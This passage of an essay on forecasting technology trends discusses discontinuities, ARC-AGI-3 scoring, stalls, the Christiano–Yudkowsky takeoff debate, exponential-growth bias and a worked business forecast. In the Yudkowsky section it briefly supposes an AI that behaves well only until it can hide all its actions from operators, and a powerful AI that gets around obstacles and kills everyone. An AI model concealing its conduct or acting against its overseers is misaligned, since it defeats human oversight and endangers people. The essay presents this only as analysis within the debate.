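A discontinuity may also mark the start of faster growth. The rate of progress changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Superconducting temperatures, for example, rose by an average of 5.7 K a year after the jump. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should raise the expected growth rate as well as the starting level.

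### Why these results don't give a base rate

AI Impacts found a large, robust discontinuity in 12 of its 38 trends, or 32%. This share can't be generalised to all technologies, because the researchers were looking for jumps. They gathered around ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, talking to people they knew and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. Discover reported that they also offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. They then favoured measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which they could find data.

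AI Impacts describes its results as a loose upper bound on how common discontinuities are. This bound is approximate because the researchers examined some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. The same upward bias affects the estimate that a trend had, on average, about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust discontinuity.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to estimate a base rate from technologies that nobody had selected for jumps in progress. He took 50 from Wikipedia's pages on the history of technology, read about each one, and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous. He thought that 19 probably had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the discontinuities "big", including those in aviation, printing, radar and transistors, which gives a base rate of 24%. He then assumed that a third of these would meet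 AI Impacts' stricter standard, which leaves four, or 8% of the 50.

To estimate a yearly rate, Sempere took each technology that had a big discontinuity and counted the years before it happened, starting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later. The average was 88 years, which implies a chance of about 1% a year for technologies that ever have a big discontinuity. If we know nothing else about a technology, these figures imply a chance of between 0.8% and 2.3% over the next ten years.

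The estimate is useful mainly because there is so little else, and it has several weaknesses:

- Sempere made the judgments alone and quickly. He acknowledged that someone interested in discontinuities might see too many of them.
- He had no fixed threshold in years, so his "big" jumps aren't directly comparable with AI Impacts' "large" ones.
- Even if every judgment was correct, a random sample of 50 would leave the 24% uncertain by about 12 percentage points in either direction.
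- The yearly rate depends on when the clock starts. Counting from the first mention of each technology, and including printing, gives an average wait of 1,055 years and a rate of 0.1%.
- The waits ranged from 13 to 163 years, so a constant 1% a year is at best a rough description.

The list also mixes broad fields, such as aviation, with narrow products, such as condoms. Sempere found big jumps in 24% of each group, even though a broad field might have more opportunities for one.

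Another problem is that some of his big jumps, such as nuclear weapons and the transistor, were the arrival of a new technology. They are evidence about how often something new overtakes an older method. Someone extending the price trend of an established product, such as memory chips, faces a different risk, which may be larger or smaller.

### A jump on one measure but not another

Early nuclear weapons show no clear jump in cost-effectiveness over conventional explosives. AI Impacts estimates that each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, or $111,000 per ton with the whole wartime programme included. TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The comparison is rough, partly because the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

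Similarly, the first Atlantic telegraph cable jumped 2,085 years ahead of the trend only for short messages. It took 16 hours to transmit a 98-word message, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

Changing the assumed shape of the trend can matter as much as changing the measure. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But the size of British warships had been growing closer to super-exponentially, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

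AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoothest on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for improvements and find many small ones. The wider results fit this idea. Grace's group studied 16 "product features", such as the size of a ship, which are desirable but not the product's main purpose. These averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, counting the less robust ones, while the other 22 measures averaged 0.7.

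This suggests that forecasters should extrapolate cost-effectiveness rather than size or speed where they can, although the measure that changes smoothly is not always the important one. The military significance of nuclear weapons came largely from a single aircraft's ability to destroy a city, which the cost per ton of TNT doesn't capture. An analyst with enough measures to choose from can also describe almost any history as smooth or abrupt afterwards, so a forecaster testing whether a trend will break has to choose the measure beforehand.

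### Who is surprised

Whether a discontinuity in the record surprises someone depends on what they already knew. According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, most physicists came to believe from about 1939 that nuclear weapons were plausible. Those who worked on the bomb had years to get used to the idea, while the public learned of it in August 1945. The discontinuity in superconductors surprised specialists too, because their theory had seemed to rule it out.

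Smooth progress can also surprise people who weren't following it. European and American shipbuilders improved steamships gradually over half a century, but most people in Edo, now Tokyo, first saw one in 1853, when an American naval squadron sailed into the bay.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale to anyone who checks a fast-moving technology only occasionally. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling at its recent rate, a manager who tries the best AI model once every two years will each time be using one whose time horizon is almost fifty times as long as the last one's. It is reasonable for the manager to call this a sudden break and for a researcher who tests every new model to call it normal progress. A firm's plans can fail because its managers are surprised in this way, even if the trend never breaks.

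### ARC-AGI-3 and scores with a ceiling

AI systems made one of their largest leaps of 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions, where the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve every game and that the best AI systems scored below 1% in March (the top score was about 0.5%). On its standard test setup, ARC Prize measured 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in early September.

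The scoring rule exaggerates some improvements and hides others. The score for each completed level is the number of actions a human needs divided by the number the AI needs, squared and capped at 100%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that an agent needing twice as many actions as a person keeps only 25% of the credit. If an AI system completes every level and the number of actions it needs on each one halves at regular intervals, its score on a level quadruples with each halving until it reaches the cap, and then stops rising.

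| Actions needed, compared with a person | Score |
|---|---|
| 16 times as many | 0.4% |
| 8 times | 1.6% |
| 4 times | 6.3% |
| Twice | 25% |
| The same number | 100% |

Efficiency doubles at every step, but three-quarters of the points come in the last step. Someone watching the score would see almost no change for three steps, then an apparent breakthrough, and then no further progress, even if the system kept improving.

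The weighting of levels adds to this effect. As *Schema* (2026) explains, later levels of each game count for more, and an agent earns credit only for levels it completes. For example, if each level's weight equaled its number, an agent that played the first two of six levels as well as a person and then got stuck would score 14%.

This doesn't prove that the underlying ability grew steadily in 2026. If GPT-6 Astra and the best model in March had both completed every level, their scores would imply that the number of actions fell from 14 times the human number to 1.3 times, an elevenfold improvement in less than six months. But a low score can also mean that a model failed to finish most levels, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the total score alone. The broader Epoch Capabilities Index rose at a roughly steady rate over the same period, which suggests that the leap was at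 least partly specific to this test.

AI Impacts' method gives contradictory results here. From March to July the score rose by about 7.4 points a month. September's score came about three months ahead of a linear trend but nearly three weeks behind an exponential one, which had the score doubling every three weeks. The score could not have kept growing exponentially for long, because doubling 30% twice would take it past 100%.

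The test setup also affects scores. On the same day in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory, a gain of 37 points with no change to the model.

### Trends that stall

AI Impacts looked only for progress that came early, but its formula also works for progress that comes late, when D is negative. Superconductors are an example of this too. Between 1986 and 1993 the record temperature rose from 35 to 133 K, or 14 K a year. A forecaster who extended that line would have expected room-temperature superconductors by about 2005.

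The record temperature for superconductivity at ordinary pressure stayed at 133 K for more than thirty years. *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues, 2026) reports a new record of 151 K. At the rate of progress from 1986 to 1993, the additional 18 K would have taken a little over a year rather than 33, so it arrived about 32 years late.

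This stall depends on the measure, because the record under extreme pressure kept rising, to 164 K in 1994 and as high as 260 K in 2019. Deng and colleagues built on that progress by squeezing a known material until its superconducting temperature rose, cooling it to 4 K and releasing the pressure quickly. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*, a fast release leaves the atoms no time to return fully to their normal arrangement. The improved state is fragile, however. One sample's superconducting temperature fell from 147 K to 143 K after the researchers warmed it to room temperature.

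A long stall can follow a jump. The Egyptians went from the Pyramid of Djoser to one of 146.5 metres in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years. Shipbuilders took about forty years to exceed the *Great Eastern* on many measures. It had lost money for years and never filled its holds, so there was little reason to build a bigger one. Both records depended on someone being willing to pay for great size, and both far exceeded what other builders wanted. A jump is therefore not always a sign of faster growth. Faster growth seems more likely when the jump comes from a new method that others can improve, as it did with superconductors in 1987.

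No comparable project has counted stalls, so their base rate is even less certain than that of jumps. Stalls also take longer to recognise than jumps, because at first they look like ordinary pauses. In the random-walk model of costs, three years without any fall in the price of solar modules would be only about one standard deviation from the forecast. Similarly, the superconductivity record had stood for seven years by 2000, but it had also stood still from 1974 to 1986, just before its largest jump.

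## How to weigh a trend against the chance of surprise

A record that has stood still for seven years may be near its limit or about to jump, and a forecaster has to choose a number without knowing which. People who forecast AI have argued for years about how closely that number should follow the past trend. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, starts from the measured trend and wants strong evidence before departing from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks forecasters can seldom tell from a trend when a decisive capability will arrive. The two debated in writing in September 2021, starting with Yudkowsky's comments on *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano's 2018 essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). They were arguing about how suddenly AI would transform the world, but most of their reasons apply to other technologies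 too.

### Christiano's case for the trend

Christiano argues that a technology's usefulness tends to rise in many small steps, because developers work on whatever makes a product more useful. A very powerful system will have a slightly weaker predecessor that somebody had a reason to build and sell. If a company can raise a certain sum to build an AI system able to take over the world, it was almost certainly worth someone's while to raise half as much six months earlier for a system that could transform the world but not take it over, and to earn enormous profits in the meantime. He adds that the more money people have already put into a technology, the fewer easy gains are left for a newcomer. He concludes that forecasters should extend the current trend and estimate when it will cross the level they care about.

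His argument allows for jumps in fields where little money has been spent. He says AlphaGo came when a large laboratory took on a problem that individual programmers had been working on, and he estimates that even that jump equalled only a few years of progress. He would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending on research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

Christiano predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, several times the present rate. He also expects AI to speed up AI research, with doubling times that might shrink from twelve months to six and then three. That growth would be super-exponential, and the pattern would have to end within two years. But he thinks the effects of AI would already be large and obvious for a period before this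 acceleration.

### Yudkowsky's case against it

Yudkowsky accepts that powerful systems have weaker predecessors but denies that the predecessors must have proportionate effects. One of his examples is a nuclear reactor, where each neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation, so the number of neutrons changes by a factor of k^n after n generations. After 10,000 generations, about 0.005% of the original number remains if k is 0.999, but the number grows about 22,000-fold if k is 1.001. Someone who plotted k as builders assembled the reactor would see a smooth line, with no visible change where k passes 1.

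Enrico Fermi's team predicted almost exactly which layer of uranium and graphite would start the first reactor by extrapolating neutron measurements as the pile grew. They could do this because they knew from theory what to measure and which value mattered. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest when forecasters know neither.

Yudkowsky thinks general intelligence is such a case, because chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have achieved nothing like human technology. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to produce useful technology, whereas AI developers are trying to produce it, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky answers that a fairly small change in design produced a huge range of new abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for. A similar change might be possible in AI.

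An AI system's behaviour could also change abruptly while its abilities improve smoothly. A system that wanted to act against its operators would have a reason to behave well while it could hide only 95% of what it did, but would have a reason to act against them once it could hide everything.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect economic statistics to give much warning either. He says researchers can already design a vaccine in about a day and most of the remaining wait is for approval, so designing one in an hour would change little. He expects economic growth to look ordinary until an AI system is powerful enough to get around such obstacles, at which point he thinks it would probably kill everyone.

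Yudkowsky also argues that people find the relevant trend only afterwards, when someone can always pick out earlier systems that seemed to lead up to whatever happened. AlphaGo's components had plenty of precursors, for example, but they didn't form a smooth line on a chart of Go-playing strength. When Christiano suggested measuring the speed of AI research, Yudkowsky asked what the vertical axis would be.

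In an earlier essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky wrote that important technologies often "still seem decades away, five years before they show up", even to leading scientists. Wilbur Wright's remark about fifty years fits this pattern. The title refers to experiments in which smoke drifted into a waiting room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but students in groups often stayed put because nobody wanted to look foolish. A fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave. Yudkowsky expects no equivalent signal for AI, so anyone who waits for general agreement will probably act too late.

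Yudkowsky's historical cases are all technologies that did arrive. Fusion power seemed about two decades away in 1955, and it still hasn't come. If technologies look remote both when they are five years away and when they are fifty, we can infer very little from how remote they look. That supports his claim that there will be no alarm, but it is no reason to think any particular technology is close.

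### Testing the two views

Christiano's best reply is that if progress jumps suddenly at the decisive moment, there should be smaller jumps beforehand. In that case, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes appear suddenly. He also complains that Yudkowsky claims credit for surprises he didn't predict. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to feel very surprised if Codex, OpenAI's coding model, stagnated for five years, or if it improved dramatically within two and programmers everywhere adopted it, so either outcome would give his view little support.

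Yudkowsky reasonably answers that regulation and slow adoption can keep a technical jump from leading to a commercial one, and that a system can cross a decisive threshold for the first time only once. Years of smooth progress are therefore weak evidence about what happens at the threshold. This makes his position consistent but very hard to test in advance.

Some of their more specific expectations have since become testable, with mixed results:

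- Christiano expected investment in AI to grow very quickly, eventually into the trillions of dollars, which Yudkowsky called "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model. By 2025 the largest American technology companies were investing several hundred billion dollars a year, mostly in data centres. That is closer to what Christiano expected, though well short of trillions.
- Christiano also predicted that competitors would erode the large markup on Nvidia's chips, and that its shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, such as the chip maker TSMC. Over the next four years Nvidia's shares rose roughly eightfold while TSMC's little more than doubled. Heavy investment by rivals didn't close that gap as quickly as he expected.
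- In a later exchange, Christiano gave an 8% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. It did so in 2025. Someone who had found their two views equally credible should now favour Yudkowsky's by about two to one on this evidence, which is a modest change, since both had thought the result unlikely.

The disagreement is partly about which quantities matter. A measured quantity can follow a steady trend while what people can do with it changes suddenly. A firm that wants to know when a computation will cost less than a dollar can extrapolate the price trend directly, so Christiano's approach is the better starting point. For a firm that wants to know when software could run a department without supervision, the difficulty is that nobody knows what score on which test would be enough. The trend in scores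 still shows how fast the software is improving, but the forecast has to include a lot of uncertainty about the threshold.

### People underestimate exponential growth

People are particularly bad at extrapolating exponential growth unaided, so judgement is a poor substitute for a fitted trend. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people five yearly values of a pollution index (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked what it would be five years later. The values grow by a factor of about 2.7 a year, so the answer is about 22,000. Nine out of ten people gave less than half of that.

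Wagenaar and Sagaria found a simple formula for the mistake. If a series is growing by a factor of e^b each year, people extend it as though it grew by

α · e^(βb)

where α reflects a person's willingness to give large numbers and β is the share of the growth rate they take into account. If α and β were both 1, the forecast would be perfect. According to Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, β was only about 0.2 for most people who saw a table of numbers, and about 0.04 for those who saw a graph.

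If a technology doubles every year, a person with α at 1 and β at 0.2 would expect it to grow by 15% a year. Over five years, they would expect 2-fold growth instead of 32-fold. An error that large could easily lead a firm to expect a useful product only after its planning period ends.

Participants in the follow-up studies were asked to forecast on the assumption that nothing would stop the process. Their forecasts therefore can't be explained by a belief that such growth couldn't last, though that belief would have been sensible in real life.

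Seeing more data points can make people worse at forecasting exponential growth. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 students the same growth with three, five or seven points. Students who saw three points gave forecasts about three times as high as those who saw seven, and so came closer to the right answer. Wagenaar and Timmers think people look at the differences between neighbouring values, which are smaller when there are more points. A manager who follows a fast-growing measure every month may therefore expect less growth than one who checks it once a year.

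Timmers and Wagenaar found that people judged exponential decline much better than growth, with β between 0.5 and 0.7 for the typical participant. A quarter of participants made nearly correct forecasts. This suggests showing a manager the falling cost of a computation rather than the rising number of computations a dollar buys, although both describe the same progress.

Later research on epidemics found similar effects. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, participants forecast the number of infections from either a daily growth rate or the equivalent doubling time.

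| Growth | How described | Median forecast | Correct answer | Share who underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 9% a day | 5,000 | 12,923 | 65% |
| Slower | Doubles every 8 days | 15,000 | 13,105 | 41% |
| Faster | 26% a day | 15,000 | 999,253 | 90% |
| Faster | Doubles every 3 days | 256,000 | 997,376 | 67% |

Doubling times made forecasts much more accurate, but the median for fast growth was still only about a quarter of the correct figure. A logarithmic scale helps too. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, people who saw epidemic curves on an ordinary scale greatly underestimated later cases, while those who saw a logarithmic scale made forecasts close to the correct values.

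Experience and education do not reliably prevent people from underestimating exponential growth. In March 2020, *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* asked people how many coronavirus cases there had been on each of the previous five days. Their average answers followed almost a straight line and underestimated the growth by 46%. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that the bias occurs even among people with advanced training in mathematics.

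People also underestimate the effect of a slowdown. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, participants forecast the number of cases under fast and slow growth, and estimated how many cases slower growth would avoid. That estimate should equal the difference between the two forecasts. Among those who estimated avoided cases first, between two-thirds and three-quarters gave a smaller number than their own forecasts implied. A forecaster who relies on intuition may therefore misjudge both the trend and the effect of a slowdown.

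### Help from a simple program

Any spreadsheet can easily correct the arithmetic. The natural logarithms of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 are about 1.1, 1.9, 3.0, 4.0 and 5.0. They rise by about 1 a year, so five years later the logarithm will be about 10 and the number itself about 22,000 (e^10).

*An Experimental Study of the Impact of a Computer-based Decision Aid* (O'Donnell and Arnott, 1997) tested how a computer-based aid affects people's forecasts of exponential data. *The Effect of User-Developed DDS Applications of Forecasting Decision-Making Performance* (Kasper, 1985) found that participants in a business game who built their own decision support models forecast their simulated firm's results significantly better than the others did. Building a model may have made them think harder about the firm, so some of the improvement may not have come from the software.

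A program that fits a curve can't determine whether the growth will continue. Timmers and Wagenaar told participants in their experiments to assume that growth would continue. Outside the laboratory, someone has to estimate the chance of a slowdown or a jump and combine it with the fitted trend.

### A forecast in three steps

Suppose a firm can automate a type of decision once some measure of software performance has doubled five more times. The measure has doubled every year on average for ten years, with yearly noise of half a doubling. The firm wants to know the chance that software will be past the threshold in four years.

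If the trend continues, the central forecast is four doublings, one short of the threshold. The error formula for a random walk with drift, applied to logarithms to base 2, gives a variance of

0.5² × (4 + 4²/10) = 1.4

and a standard deviation of 1.18 doublings. The threshold is one doubling above the central forecast, or 0.85 standard deviations. In a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding that is 20%.

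The next step allows for a lasting slowdown. The firm puts 20% weight on growth having already fallen to half a doubling a year. In that case the central forecast is only two doublings, and the chance of reaching five is about 0.6%. The weighted average is

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 0.6% = 16%

Finally, the firm assumes a 1% chance each year of a jump large enough to cross the threshold regardless of the trend. The chance of at least one such jump in four years is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. A jump changes the outcome only in the 84% of cases where the software would otherwise have fallen short, so this possibility adds 3.3 percentage points and brings the final forecast to 19%.

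The result is almost the same as the trend alone gave, because the slowdown and the jump nearly cancel. This is a coincidence of the numbers chosen. The table shows how the result changes when the firm varies one input at a time.

| Input | Value used | Less favourable | Result | More favourable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed | 5 | 6 | 7% | 4 | 43% |
| Years ahead | 4 | 3 | 5% | 5 | 44% |
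| Doublings per year | 1 | 0.75 | 7% | 1.25 | 43% |
| Yearly noise, in doublings | 0.5 | 0.25 | 7% | 1 | 32% |
| Weight on halved growth | 20% | 40% | 16% | 0% | 23% |
| Yearly chance of a jump | 1% | 0.1% | 16% | 2% | 23% |

The threshold, the date and the growth rate affect the forecast most. An error of one doubling in the threshold changes the forecast far more than doubling the chance of a jump or the weight on a slowdown. Forecasters would therefore learn more by finding out how good the software needs to be than by arguing about jumps.

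More noise raises the chance here because the threshold lies above the central forecast, but would lower it if the threshold lay below. The calculation treats each year's shock as independent, although Farmer and Lafond found that technology costs behave as if part of each shock carries over into the next year. Their correction would raise the final forecast from 19% to 24%.

Which assumption matters most can depend on the question. Over eight years, the forecast is 95% with no weight on a slowdown, 83% with the original 20% weight and 71% with 40%, so the possibility of slower growth matters much more. If the threshold were ten doublings away and the date still four years ahead, the forecast would be about 4%, nearly all of it from the assumed jump. A jump that large should probably have a lower probability than the one assumed.

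The 1% is a guess informed by a weak base rate. It matches Sempere's rough yearly figure for technologies that have a big discontinuity at some point, and the rate for a technology chosen without knowing that would be much lower. But the firm may need only a small jump. Near the end of the four years, one extra doubling could be enough, and AI Impacts didn't count jumps worth less than ten years of progress. The noise already includes ordinary good years, so treating them as jumps would count them twice.

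Christiano's arguments give reasons to adjust the rate. A jump is more likely if few people have worked on the problem and a much richer organisation is about to start, and less likely if many well-funded companies already compete on exactly this measure. Even if a technology has a one-in-four chance of jumping at some point in its history, the chance that it jumps in the four years that matter to the firm may be much smaller.

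Yudkowsky's objection affects the first row of the table more than the last. He doubts that the firm knows how many doublings it needs, or that this measure tracks the ability in question. If four, five and six doublings seem equally likely to be the number needed, the forecast becomes the average of 43%, 19% and 7%, or 23%. If the firm doesn't trust the measure at all, estimating the trend more precisely won't help, and the firm should look for a better measure.

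### Using the forecast

The example is a reason to write down the quantity and the threshold before fitting a trend. A firm can test the forecast "Software will decide 95% of a fixed set of past claims as our senior clerks did", whereas "Software will be as good as a claims clerk" is too imprecise. Writing the definition first also discourages people from deciding afterwards which trend they should have followed. The definition should include the required success rate, because progress at 50% reliability may be much faster than at 99%.

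The firm can also fit the trend to several windows of data. Suppose growth averaged 1.25 doublings a year over the last three years, but one a year over all ten. The shorter window gives a forecast of 43%, even after allowing for the larger error in a rate based on three years, and the longer one gives 19%. Unless the firm has a good reason to prefer one, it could weight them equally and forecast 31%. Using only one window would hide the 24-point difference between them, which is larger than the whole effect of the slowdown and the jump.

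The range around a forecast should widen for years further ahead. In the example, one standard deviation multiplies or divides the forecast level by 1.4 after one year, 2.3 after four and 4.7 after ten. A margin of error that stays the same for every year will be too wide for next year or too narrow for distant years.

Adoption needs a separate forecast with its own ceiling and delays. If the software has a 19% chance of being good enough within four years, and the firm thinks that software that good would have a 30% chance of being approved, connected and running by then, the chance that the firm will be using it is about 6%. Someone who reads the 19% as a forecast of automation would overstate the chance of use threefold. If the software were already good enough, only the second probability would matter.

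The firm should also decide in advance what result would change its mind. In two years, the measure should have doubled twice if the old trend continues and once if the growth rate has halved. The standard deviation over that period is about 0.77 doublings, so a single low reading can't clearly separate the two. If the measure has doubled once, Bayes' rule raises the weight on a slowdown from 20% to 37%. A slowdown becomes the more likely explanation only if the measure has risen by less than about 60%. Writing this threshold down now makes it harder to excuse a poor result later, or to abandon a good trend after one disappointing year.

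The deadline forecast would change much more than the opinion about the trend. After only one doubling in two years, the software would need four more in the remaining two. The chance of meeting the original date would be about 2%, almost all of it from the possibility of a jump.

### When to look for a robust choice

A single probability is most useful when every reasonable estimate leads to the same decision, or when a firm makes many similar decisions and the errors can average out. Neither condition holds for a large, one-time decision when reasonable forecasts range from 7% to 43%. A firm in that position can look for a robust option, one that gives an acceptable result across the plausible outcomes even if it isn't the best in any of them.

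Suppose the firm in the example must choose how to handle its decisions over the next four years. It can sign a four-year contract for its present decision support system, pay more for a contract it renews each year, or rebuild its operations for automation now. The table gives the total cost in thousands of dollars.

| Option | Software falls short | Software passes the threshold |
|---|---|---|
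| Four-year contract | 100 | 200 |
| Yearly renewal | 120 | 110 |
| Rebuild now | 180 | 80 |

The four-year contract has the lowest expected cost if the chance of passing the threshold is below 18%, and yearly renewal has the lowest if the chance is between 18% and 67%. The first version of the forecast, 20%, favours renewal. Adding the slowdown lowers it to 16%, which favours the contract, and adding the jump raises it to 19%, which favours renewal again. These estimates are not reliable enough for such small changes to decide between the two options.

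Yearly renewal is expected to cost about $12,000 more than the long contract if the chance is 7%, and about $27,000 less if it is 43%. The firm can also compare the options by regret, which is how much more an option costs than the best one for the outcome that occurs. Renewal has a maximum regret of $30,000, compared with $80,000 for rebuilding and $120,000 for the long contract, so the firm can choose renewal without agreeing on an exact probability.

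The robust choice depends on which outcomes people put in the table, and one extreme but very unlikely outcome can determine it. Flexibility also costs money each time a firm buys it. If all the reasonable forecasts were below 5%, the long contract would be the sensible choice despite its larger possible regret.

The case for a robust choice is stronger when a mistake is hard to reverse, or when preparation takes longer than any warning is likely to allow. If training staff and changing approval rules takes three years, but the firm will know only one year ahead that the software is good enough, waiting for certainty will make the firm two years late. Yudkowsky's essay about fire alarms makes essentially this argument about AI, where he thinks being late would mean human extinction. People can accept the argument for preparing early without sharing his estimate of the danger. The smoother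 trends Christiano expects would weaken that argument only if they gave enough warning to prepare.
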